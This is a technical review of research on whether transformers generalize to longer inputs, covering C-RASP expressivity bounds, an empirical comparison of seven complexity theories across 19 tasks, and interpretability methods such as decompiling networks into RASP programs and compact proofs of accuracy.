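Yang and colleagues illustrate this with x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481, a counterexample to Euler's conjecture that none exists. A string that encodes this solution needs one letter for each unit of w⁴, or more than 3 × 10²² letters. A program that accepts only strings encoding positive solutions would therefore reject every string anyone could test, but it isn't equivalent to a program that rejects all strings.

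The earlier bounds still hold because they cover narrower classes. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues can't make comparisons that involve constants, such as "at most four more opening than closing brackets". Yang and colleagues prove that these programs can't recognize brackets up to a fixed nesting depth, though ordinary two-layer C-RASP programs can. Izzo and colleagues' two-layer transformers have feed-forward networks whose output can change only gradually. To check whether two counts are exactly equal, a network has to detect a difference in an attention average that shrinks like 1/n, which seems to require a sudden jump in its output. Every translation of C-RASP into transformers that Yang and colleagues know of includes such a jump.

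It can be easier to find out whether a task extends to longer inputs at all. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. If it does, researchers know that the idealized learner will eventually succeed on the task, but they may still not know how long the training inputs must be.

### How rounding makes the threshold computable

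The impossibility result applies to transformers that round everywhere except inside attention. If they also round inside attention, a computable bound exists. Yang and colleagues prove that such transformers are equivalent to the positive fragment of C-RASP, in which a program can compare a count with a constant but can't subtract one count from another. For these programs, the length complexity grows exponentially with program size.

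Any bound on input length for this fragment must grow exponentially with program size. A program that outputs yes only for a string of exactly n a's has to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. A program with a 20-bit constant may therefore not output yes until the input is about a million symbols long.

Rounding helps because it stops transformers from comparing counts that can grow without limit, which the impossibility proof relies on to check products. A fixed-precision head can count only up to some limit, so these transformers can't encode arbitrary Diophantine equations. For the same reason, the bound doesn't cover the majority task or some others on which trained transformers do extend to longer inputs.

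Checking every string up to an exponential length would require a doubly exponential number of checks. Zetzsche and colleagues reduce this to an exponential number by proving that whenever two programs in the positive fragment differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b".

This result may explain an apparent exception to the C-RASP theory. Parity restricted to strings with at most k a's has a C-RASP program for every k, yet transformers trained on it fail on longer inputs even when k is only about 50. The program lists every even number up to k, so its size grows with k, and the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's only has to store k, so its bound grows polynomially. Trained networks performed this task almost perfectly on longer inputs.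 But these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that restricted parity needs so many examples.

### A few long strings or many short ones

Real training uses a sample of strings, so both their number and their length matter. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues bounded number and length together for fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding. They again use an automaton that compares two transformers, here the trained network and one that computes the task correctly. Let C be an upper limit on how many times this automaton can change state, and let s be the number of token types.

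Until the automaton reaches a final state, each random token moves it forward with probability at least 1/s. The probability that a random string of K tokens takes it to a final state is therefore at least a(K), the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If the network fits N random training strings of up to K tokens, then with high probability its error rate at every length from K upwards is at most

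constant × B / (N · a(K)),

where B depends mainly on the sizes of the two networks. With two token types and C = 20:

| Training length K | a(K) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 56% |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of strings that the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000. Increasing the length further reduces that number by less than half, because a(K) is already above one half. Below length 20, the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

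Henry and colleagues tested this on three families of tasks. The network had to determine whether a string contained at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, whether all k letters of an alphabet had occurred, or which letters had so far followed the current one. They trained the networks in the ordinary way in 32-bit arithmetic and tested them on strings five times the training length. With the same total number of training tokens, fewer but longer strings often gave much better results. Harder versions of each task required longer training strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network made little difference.

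The alphabet task shows why longer training strings help. A random string of 15 letters has about a 1 in 335,000 chance of containing every letter of a 15-letter alphabet, while a random string of 50 letters has about a 60% chance. A training set of short strings therefore includes almost no examples where the answer is yes.

The experiments support the predicted trade-off between number and length, but they don't support particular values of C. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too large to give realistic values. They also kept only the networks that fitted their training data perfectly, so the results don't show how often ordinary training succeeds.

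### From length n to length 10n

Passing every test up to length n does not by itself guarantee correct answers at length 10n. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can answer yes exactly when a string contains at least 2^p a's. With p = 8, it answers no to every string of up to 255 symbols. On a task whose correct answer is always no, it would therefore pass every test up to that length, then fail on the string of 256 a's.

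If a network answers every input up to length n correctly, it is guaranteed to be correct at every length, provided n is at least the length complexity of a class that contains both the network and the correct solution. For fixed-precision transformers, such an n exists and can be computed, but it is far too large for exhaustive testing.

Analysing the weights directly avoids running every input, but it is also hard in the worst case. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers whether a two-layer transformer with finite arithmetic can produce a certain output on some input up to a given length. One such input proves that it can, but proving that none exists is co-NP-complete, so probably no efficient method always works. Without a limit on length, the problem is harder still. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), verifying fixed-precision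 transformers is NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, and with unbounded precision no algorithm can always do it at all. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* estimates the share of weight settings, within a fixed range, that make a one-layer transformer correct on every string of length n. This suggests how informative a perfect score at that length is. The share stays roughly constant as n grows for naming the first symbol, but shrinks like 1/(n log n) for majority and like 1/n³ for naming the symbol at a given position.

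If these rates already hold at short lengths, at most about 1 in 16 of the settings that compute majority perfectly at length 51 also do so at length 511. For naming the symbol at a given position, the figure is about 1 in 1,000. Training doesn't choose settings at random, but the tasks ranked in the same order when networks were trained. Networks trained on inputs of up to 51 symbols averaged 100% accuracy at length 511 on naming the first symbol, 82.6% on majority and 59.6% on naming the symbol at a given position. Changing the position signal so that one source of error no longer grew with length raised accuracy on the last task to 85.1%.

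## Which account predicts the observed failures

The accounts make different predictions about particular tasks, so experiments can test them. For example, trained networks would fail at majority if hard attention were a good model of transformers, and they would learn parity if TC0 were a good guide. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues used such differences to compare seven theories. They worked out whether each theory predicts that each task is easy or hard for transformers, proving new results where the answer was unknown, and then trained networks to see which predictions were right.

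### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Five of the theories have already come up: the star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity. The other two, MPC and BAPO, measure how much information must move between positions to solve a task.

Massively parallel computation (MPC) models a cluster of machines that each hold a small part of the input. In each round, every machine can do any amount of computation on its own data and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. A task counts as easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough for every input size. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that transformers and such clusters can simulate each other, with about one layer per round. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) calls this correspondence very coarse, because simulating a transformer takes far more machines than that transformer can simulate.

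*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) to explain why language models fail at some tasks. In BAPO, an input can be split at any point, and the part after the split may use only a few individual tokens from the part before it and a short summary of that part, computed without access to what follows. A task is easy if a constant number of summary bits and tokens is enough at every input length. Parity needs one summary bit, while majority needs a count, which takes about log₂ n bits for an input of length n. Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson also worked on the 2026 comparison, which therefore tested their own theory.

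Besides parity, majority, binary addition, brackets and k-hop induction, the tasks include naming the symbol at a given position (index), combining two or three bits at given or hidden positions, and answering questions about graphs. Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

- **Learning at the trained size.** They trained four-layer networks with rotary encoding on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size.
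- **Length generalization.** They trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256. Three network sizes and nine positional encodings gave 27 architectures.
- **Pretrained language models.** They gave five models, the newest from March 2026, three solved examples and inputs of up to size 128, with reasoning switched off.

A task counted as easy if the best network or model scored at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect at the largest size. For brackets and addition, where the answer is a sequence, the whole sequence had to be right 90% of the time. The table shows ten of the 19 tasks. TC0 and MPC share a column because their predictions are the same on every task.

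| Task | Star-free | AC0 | TC0, MPC | C-RASP | BAPO | Learned at 256 | Extended to 256 | Language models at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | hard | hard | easy | easy | hard | yes | yes | no |
| Parity | hard | hard | easy | hard | easy | no | no | no |
| Index | hard | easy | easy | hard | easy | yes | not compared | no |
| Binary addition | hard | easy | easy | hard | hard | no | no | no |
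| Dyck-1, any depth | hard | hard | easy | easy | hard | no | yes | no |
| Dyck-2, limited depth | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | yes | no | no |
| One-hop induction | easy | easy | easy | hard | easy | yes | yes | no |
| Two-hop induction | easy | easy | easy | hard | easy | no | no | no |
| Is this edge in the list? | hard | easy | easy | hard | easy | no | no | yes |
| Is there a directed path? | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard | no | no | no |

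### How often each theory was right

C-RASP made the most correct predictions in all three experiments. A useful baseline is to classify every task as hard, which requires no theory.

| Theory | Learning at the trained size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
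| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0, MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

Of the theories that cover all 16 tasks, only C-RASP beats this simple rule on longer inputs. For language models, no theory does. TC0 scores low partly because the comparison counts every task inside it as predicted to be easy, even though TC0 is only an upper bound.

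The theories' "hard" labels were right more often than their "easy" labels. Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" labels were right at the trained size, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" labels. On longer inputs, 27 of 34 "hard" labels and 33 of 68 "easy" labels were right. Part of this gap arises because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. The two tasks about paths in graphs also account for 12 of the 34 correct "hard" labels at the trained size, since six theories predict that both are hard. But we should expect some gap, because an impossibility proof covers every trained network, while a proof that a transformer can express an algorithm doesn't show that training will succeed.

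### Majority and parity

Success on majority is the clearest evidence against hard attention as a model of trained networks. Networks learned the task at every size and generalized from 32-bit inputs to 256-bit inputs, so they can combine information from the whole input. This is weaker evidence against BAPO, because a count up to 256 takes only about eight bits to store, and a network might have room for eight bits but not for twenty.

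It also doesn't show that the networks count exactly. About 5% of random 256-bit strings have equal numbers of 1s and 0s. A network could get 19 out of 20 of these ties wrong and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and sensitivity all correctly predict that transformers fail on parity, but three of them probably give the wrong reason. With 65,536 training examples of 8 bits each, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%. There are only 256 such strings, so the networks failed to learn the answers for strings they had seen hundreds of times. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network shows that a small transformer can express parity at this length, so the obstacle must be in training, as Altabaa and colleagues also conclude.

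The sensitivity theory, the only one about training, doesn't fully explain this failure either, because Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers that learned parity up to length 10 from final answers alone. The training settings probably mattered too. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links the difficulty to the feed-forward network, where telling odd counts from even ones makes the error surface curve more sharply. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which studies the parity of a few hidden bits, suggests that more varied data weakens the useful part of each gradient update relative to the noise. That hypothesis is still untested.

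The parity result also says little about the C-RASP theorem of Huang and colleagues, whose idealized learner always fits its training data.

Another task shows that a correct prediction can rest on the wrong reason. The network reads a string of bits and two or three positions, and must output the parity of the bits at those positions. The C-RASP account correctly classes this task as hard because no program of fixed size can look up positions over an ever larger range. But the same networks learned to look up a single symbol at every size tested. They also learned the AND or OR of the chosen bits on shorter inputs, so the parity step seems to have caused the failure. Sensitivity doesn't explain the failure either, since it predicts that the task is easy.

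### One-hop lookup

C-RASP is the only theory that predicts one-hop induction is hard, and that prediction was wrong. Networks of every size learned the task, and 5 of the 27 architectures generalized to length 256. C-RASP moves information between positions only by counting, so what a position receives can't depend on its query, whereas in a real attention head it does.

To prove that C-RASP can't express one-hop induction, Altabaa and colleagues reduce another task to it. The task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's and e's contains two b's with only e's between them, which Huang and colleagues had shown C-RASP can't do. Altabaa and colleagues put the letter q before every a and b, and write every e twice. A hop from any q then leads to the letter after the previous q, which is the nearest earlier letter in the original string that wasn't an e. A program for one-hop induction could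 therefore find every b whose q leads to another b, and solve the impossible task by counting them.

However, the test strings made the lookup fairly easy. They used four symbols, with no symbol appearing twice in a row, so in 94% of long strings the last symbol had also appeared in the previous eight places. A network that searched only those eight places would have passed. The extended version of C-RASP, which can look a fixed distance back, can express that search but not the full task. The encodings that worked were relative ones, which suit a search of nearby positions. Testing the networks on strings where the last symbol's earlier occurrence is far away would show whether they search by content.

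Altabaa and colleagues also measure the effect of lacking content-dependent lookup. In their task, the input lists all L = 2ᵐ keys of m bits, each with a value of +1 or −1, and ends with one of those keys. The correct output is that key's value.

A single softmax head can do this using vectors with m + 2 entries. It scores each key by how many bits match the query, with the scores scaled so that each mismatched bit divides the key's attention weight by 3m. The wrong keys together then get less than 0.4 times the weight of the right one, so the output always has the right sign.

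A C-RASP program has to count before it knows which key the input will ask for. Its counts must therefore distinguish all 2ᴸ ways of assigning values to the keys. With s counts, each between 0 and L, there are at most (L + 1)ˢ combinations, so

s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1).

For 20-bit keys, that means at least 52,000 counts, while the softmax head needs vectors of only 22 entries. C-RASP can still solve the task for any fixed m by using one count per key. The result is therefore compatible with the equivalence between C-RASP and transformers that round their numbers, but it shows that translating a transformer into C-RASP can produce an exponentially larger program.

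In experiments with up to 64 keys, networks with softmax attention had perfect accuracy in every run. Networks restricted to uniform attention fell to about 55% at 64 keys, where guessing gives 50%. The larger uniform-attention networks had vectors of 256 entries, enough to hold the 64 counts that would solve the task, so difficulty in training probably contributed to their failure.

### Brackets

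Dyck-1 with no limit on depth is the case that supports C-RASP best, but the evidence comes from one network. Of 135 trained networks (27 architectures with five random starts each), only one generalized from 32 pairs of brackets to 256. It had no positional encoding except a token marking the start of the input. Compiling the C-RASP program for Dyck-1 produces a transformer with the same features, but Altabaa and colleagues did not examine whether the trained network counts brackets the way the compiled one does.

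The same task counts as hard in the experiment on learning at the trained size, where networks with rotary encoding handled at most 64 pairs. C-RASP classifies the task as easy, which matches only the other experiment's result. However, C-RASP's theoretical guarantees don't cover rotary encoding.

When the nesting depth was limited, by contrast, every applicable theory predicts success. Networks did learn these tasks at every size, but none of the 27 architectures generalized to strings of 256 pairs. The test was strict because a network had to predict the exact set of allowed next tokens at all 513 points in a string. If mistakes are independent, getting 90% of strings right requires about 99.98% accuracy at each point.

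C-RASP's predictions were more accurate for regular languages in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, which also proves that every regular language in C-RASP can be built from brackets of limited depth. But for each of the 125 languages in the main experiment, the researchers tried up to 1,000 random starts, stopped when five networks fitted the training lengths perfectly, and plotted the best of the five. The contrast suggests that C-RASP is better at predicting what an extensive search can find than what a few training runs will produce.

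### Pretrained models

Without reasoning, the language models succeeded at the largest size only when they had to check for a single item, such as a 0 among 1s or a particular edge in a list. They failed at majority and index, which much smaller networks had learned. BAPO explains the failure at majority but not at index, which needs only one token from before the cut. Schnabel and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini handle index without difficulty, but they tested different models.

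The pattern was reversed for checking whether an edge is in a list, which language models could do and small networks could not. The small networks learned the task at almost every size when the question came before the list and training labelled every edge as a match or not. One architecture then also worked on lists of 256 edges. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the original failure was one of learning. But putting the question first also made the task easier to compute, because the network could compare each edge with the question as it read the list.

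With reasoning set to medium, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128, including many that no model had solved without reasoning. It still failed at brackets, addition and one task that combines three chosen bits. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the unusual answer format, and between 3% and 25% of the addition answers ran out of tokens. None of the seven theories covers a model that writes out its steps. Schnabel and colleagues prove that written steps remove the limit BAPO describes in principle, because a two-bit summary and three tokens from before the cut are then enough for any problem a computer can solve, though the number of steps may be impractically large.

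### The effect of the grading

A task counts as extending to longer inputs if at least one of 135 networks passes. If every network had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would pass 74% of the time. This criterion is reasonable for testing whether training can ever find a solution, but it is a poor measure of how a typical network performs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that accuracy on longer additions splits into clear successes and clear failures across random seeds. The best run, the average run and the most common result can therefore differ widely, and a small change in the chance of success can turn a "hard" task into an "easy" one.

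The "hard" grades also depend on the search. With five random starts, an architecture that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of failing all five. Binary addition failed with all nine encodings, but these did not include position coupling. The largest network had only eight layers, and all the networks trained fairly briefly, so larger networks or longer training might solve more of the tasks.

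The choice of positional encoding mattered. Networks generalized to longer inputs on looking up a symbol within the first 20 positions with sinusoidal encodings, on one-hop induction with relative encodings, and on Dyck-1 only with no positional encoding. These results support the view that encodings cause many failures, but they don't provide a rule for choosing an encoding in advance. The direction of attention mattered less. Four of the theories assume that every position can attend to the whole input, but on most tasks networks with and without that ability generalized about equally well.

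The comparison doesn't test the rounding or dispersion accounts, because all the small networks trained at the same precision and Altabaa and colleagues did not vary the softmax temperature. Going from 32 positions to 256 raises the margin a head needs by only log 8, or about 2.1, so a head could have enough margin at these lengths and still spread its attention too thinly on much longer inputs.

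## The case for trusting a mechanism beyond the lengths where it was found

Theories such as C-RASP predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs, but networks with the same design, trained on the same task, can still behave differently. An explanation of the procedure that one trained network has learned might better predict how that network will behave. If none of the procedure's steps depend on the length of the input, there is some reason to expect them to work on longer inputs too.

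### From a trained network to a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this by converting trained transformers into short programs. Each line of a program applies at every position and so covers inputs of any length, whereas a model circuit usually connects particular positions and so applies only to inputs of one length and layout.

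Their language, D-RASP, weights positions with softmax, as a real attention head does, whereas C-RASP only counts. The method has three steps:

1. **Rewrite the network as a program.** The vector at each position starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a line, and each path through the layers becomes a variable. The rewriting is exact if layer normalization is linear, meaning that it could scale every vector by the same constant without changing the network's answers.
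2. **Remove the lines that don't matter.** The researchers train a gate on each part of the program, with a penalty for every part that stays and for every change in the output. They replace the parts they remove with constants.
3. **Replace learned numbers with known operations.** If a learned matrix can give way to a simple one, such as "the key equals the query", without changing the answers, the program uses the simple one. Otherwise the researchers inspect which inputs lead to which outputs.

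The first step produces enormous programs. In networks with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer. When the task was to name the most frequent symbol, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became a 16,201,616-line program. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which are essentially the hand-built majority head: they average the tokens and output the one with the largest share.

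The program for copying a string without repeated symbols uses two lookups. In the first, every position stores the symbol just before it. For the string c a d b, this gives:

| Symbol at the position | c | a | d | b | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored symbol | start | c | a | d | b |

In the second lookup, the network searches for an earlier position whose stored symbol matches the current symbol, and outputs the symbol at that position. A special rule matches the separator with "start", so the network writes c first. It then finds the position that stores c and writes the symbol there, which is a. The same lookup leads from a to d and from d to b. After b there is nothing left to copy, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the output. The second lookup is an induction head. The method found this procedure, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed for the task, without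 being given a procedure to look for.

### Which networks could be decompiled

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on 51 to 150. They counted a network as decompiled if, on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150, a program gave the same answer as the network at every position where the network had to make a prediction.

On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to the longer inputs, and the method could decompile it. On the other three (parity, addition and copying with repeats), no network generalized or could be decompiled. Networks generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages, and decompilation succeeded on nine of these. It failed on the other five, where the networks needed ordinary, nonlinear layer normalization. It also failed on the three languages where the networks didn't generalize.

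The match is less exact across random seeds. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds:

| Task | Extended to lengths 101–150 | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Majority | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
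| Copying the same strings backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Copying without repeated pairs of symbols | 10 | 7 |

At least three networks worked on longer inputs but could not be decompiled, and at least three others could be decompiled even though they failed on longer inputs. Finding a short program that describes a network doesn't guarantee that the network is correct, because the program can describe its failures as well as its successes.

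The method also used the longer inputs to fit and check the programs, so these results don't show that an explanation found at length 50 holds at length 150. A smaller experiment came closer to testing this. The researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and looked for programs that had to match them only up to that length. They could then decompile three of the six, but the programs did not match the networks on longer inputs, so a researcher who had seen only the short inputs would have wrongly trusted them on longer ones.

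A program's steps can stop working beyond length 150 even if they stay the same. Dispersion can weaken its lookups, and the networks have no vectors for positions beyond a fixed maximum. The 90% threshold also allows a program to differ from the network on up to one input in ten, and those inputs could include most of the rare ones that cause trouble.

The sorting program shows how much depends on the numbers inside a program. Its attention head gives the most weight to the smallest numbers above the current one, and its feed-forward network picks the number with the largest share of that weight. This closely resembles the one-stage procedure that Gatmiry and colleagues found in the sorters that fail on longer lists, yet this program sorted longer lists almost perfectly. The training data probably explain the difference. Lists of up to 50 numbers chosen from only 150 are much more crowded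 than lists of 16 chosen from several hundred, so the network had already been trained on runs of consecutive integers.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof would cover rare inputs as well as common ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of trained networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without feed-forward networks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4.

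There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The explanation allows a much shorter proof. Because attention computes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other). Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst about everything it leaves out.

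| Method | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention scores depend on size | 70.2% | About 2 million |

A proof of this kind also measures how good the explanation is. Proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy when the head's scores depended more purely on the size of the numbers, as the explanation assumes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, whatever method produced them.

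The approach has trouble with small, unexplained errors. In a real network, such errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The problem may be worse in larger networks, which multiply many more matrices.

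Each proof also covers only one input length, so it doesn't guarantee correct answers on longer inputs. In the four-number networks, the head gives 41 about 53% of the weight on the input 41, 40, 40, 40. If the same head could read a fifth number and that number were also 40, the weight on 41 would drop to 46%, and the network would probably answer 40, even though "attend more to larger numbers and copy them" would still describe the head correctly.

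### Proofs that cover every size

Mohsenvand proved 23 trained layers correct on inputs of every size. The proofs rely on two finite checks of each layer's weights. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, confirmed the result for nine of the layers.

The layers work alongside a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed. The language model reads statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the layers have to work out whether one person is an ancestor of another. Layers trained on at most 16 statements answered every question correctly with 1,000 statements, on all six random seeds. The language model's accuracy without the layers fell to 44%.

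For each pair of mentions of people, the layer stores three yes-or-no bits. In every round, it looks for a third mention that links the two, as a mother links a grandmother to a grandchild, and may then switch on more bits for the pair. Three features of this design make the proof possible:

- The layer reads attention at zero temperature and passes only bits from round to round, which avoids dispersion and carried error.
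- Each test depends only on the pair's input pattern and its bits. There are finitely many combinations, so a finite table describes the whole trained layer.
- Bits never switch off, and a bit that is on can only help a test to pass. Adding more statements can therefore add bits but never remove any.

Checking the layer on one small template covers every input whose correct answer is no. The template has two groups, one for descendants of the first person in the question and one for everyone else. A parent in the first group can't have a child in the second, because that child would also be a descendant. Every such input, however long, therefore maps onto the template, and any bit the layer switches on for the input also switches on for the template. So if the layer outputs no on the template, it outputs no on all of these inputs.

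The other check covers inputs whose right answer is yes, where a chain of statements leads from the first person to the second. It confirms that the layer can join the two halves of a chain whenever it has found both. The layer can therefore find chains of every length, and because their length doubles each round, a chain of L statements takes about log₂ L rounds plus a constant. The other statements in the input can't turn the yes into a no, because they can only add bits.

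The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, that each statement and the question name two different people, and that the language model reads the statements correctly. If it misreads one, the answer can still be wrong.

An ordinary transformer has none of the three features. In particular, every extra token takes softmax weight from the others, so adding text can undo a conclusion the network would otherwise reach. These proofs therefore show that training can find a procedure that is correct at every size, in a layer designed so that this can be checked. They give little reason to trust an explanation of a standard transformer at untested lengths.

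### Predicting a specific failure

The best available test of an explanation of a large language model is whether it predicts something surprising. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, which don't directly give the width of a line. It estimates the number of characters since the last line break, compares this with the length of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word still fits.

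Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over a limited window. In effect, it multiplies the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. To check that the model uses the estimate, the researchers replaced the part of the internal vector that stores it with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model started a new line.

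The researchers then looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text. In files that list changes to computer code, some of the heads attend to the string @@, which separates sections. This suggested that @@ might also distract the heads in ordinary prose, where it has no such function. When they inserted it without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably.

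They tried 180 other pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Most changed the prediction only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. The few pairs that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. The explanation thus led them to an unusual weakness that testing with ordinary text would probably have missed.

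This prediction concerned unusual input at a familiar length. The mechanism also suggests that the model would fail on long lines, because each head's estimate stops rising once the last line break is far enough back. The researchers did not test this, since they used line widths of only 15 to 150 characters.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

An explanation can also help identify which of a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs are right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" and has to supply the other name, "Anna". Earlier work had found that models store whether the answer is the first or the second name.

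To judge the model's answer on a new sentence, the researchers copy this stored value into several runs on ordinary sentences that the model had completed correctly. Suppose the model chose the name that came first in the new sentence. If the copied value makes it choose the name that came first in the ordinary sentences too, the model probably used its usual mechanism on the new sentence, and the method rates the answer as likely to be right.

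The researchers then changed the inputs in ten ways that should not affect the right answer, and compared this method with others, including the model's own confidence. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Change to the input | Model's accuracy | Score from confidence | Score from the mechanism |
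|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the other name | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |

The method that uses the mechanism did best on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was smaller on the exam questions, which cover many subjects and share only a rough known mechanism.

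This supports the idea that a correct answer on unfamiliar input usually comes from the same mechanism as on familiar input. But the method requires running the model on each new input before judging the answer, so it can't predict how far the mechanism will extend. Only one of the ten changes targeted length, and it lowered the model's accuracy only from 97% to 96%.

### Attention patterns in 270 networks

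Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a network would behave on unseen inputs using only its attention on ordinary ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. In the training data, every string either balanced properly or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. The test strings, such as )(, had equal counts but bad nesting, and none was longer than 40 brackets.

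All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but they disagreed about the test strings. Of these networks, 66 accepted every test string, as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the test strings, and the nesting rule rejects all of them. A further 18, all with one layer, accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have given many wrong answers on the training data, so these 18 networks must have used some other procedure on that data.

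The researchers looked for heads whose attention separates positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far, which breaks the nesting rule, from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on ordinary strings rejected most of the test strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had such a head, so looking for one would miss about a third of them.

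On networks held out at random, the training settings (the number of layers and heads and the strength of regularization) predicted the rule better than the attention heads did, scoring 0.95 against 0.85 on the same scale as before. But when the researchers held out all the networks with one combination of depth and regularization, the settings scored only 0.54, close to guessing, while the heads still scored 0.73. The attention patterns are therefore most useful when no similar networks have been studied.

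A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Some models had heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary, and 76% of those models preferred the correct rule. This is only modest evidence, because the reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did so. Disabling the heads made almost no difference.

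In the bracket networks, some of the attention patterns that predicted the nesting rule even worked against it. Li and colleagues forced every head to attend uniformly. A network can still check nesting this way, because the C-RASP program for Dyck-1 needs only uniform attention. After the change, networks whose heads had attended to the rule-breaking positions in the test strings rejected fewer of those strings, as expected, but networks whose heads had attended to the other positions rejected more. Both kinds of head were more common in networks that follow the nesting rule, but only the first kind helped apply it.

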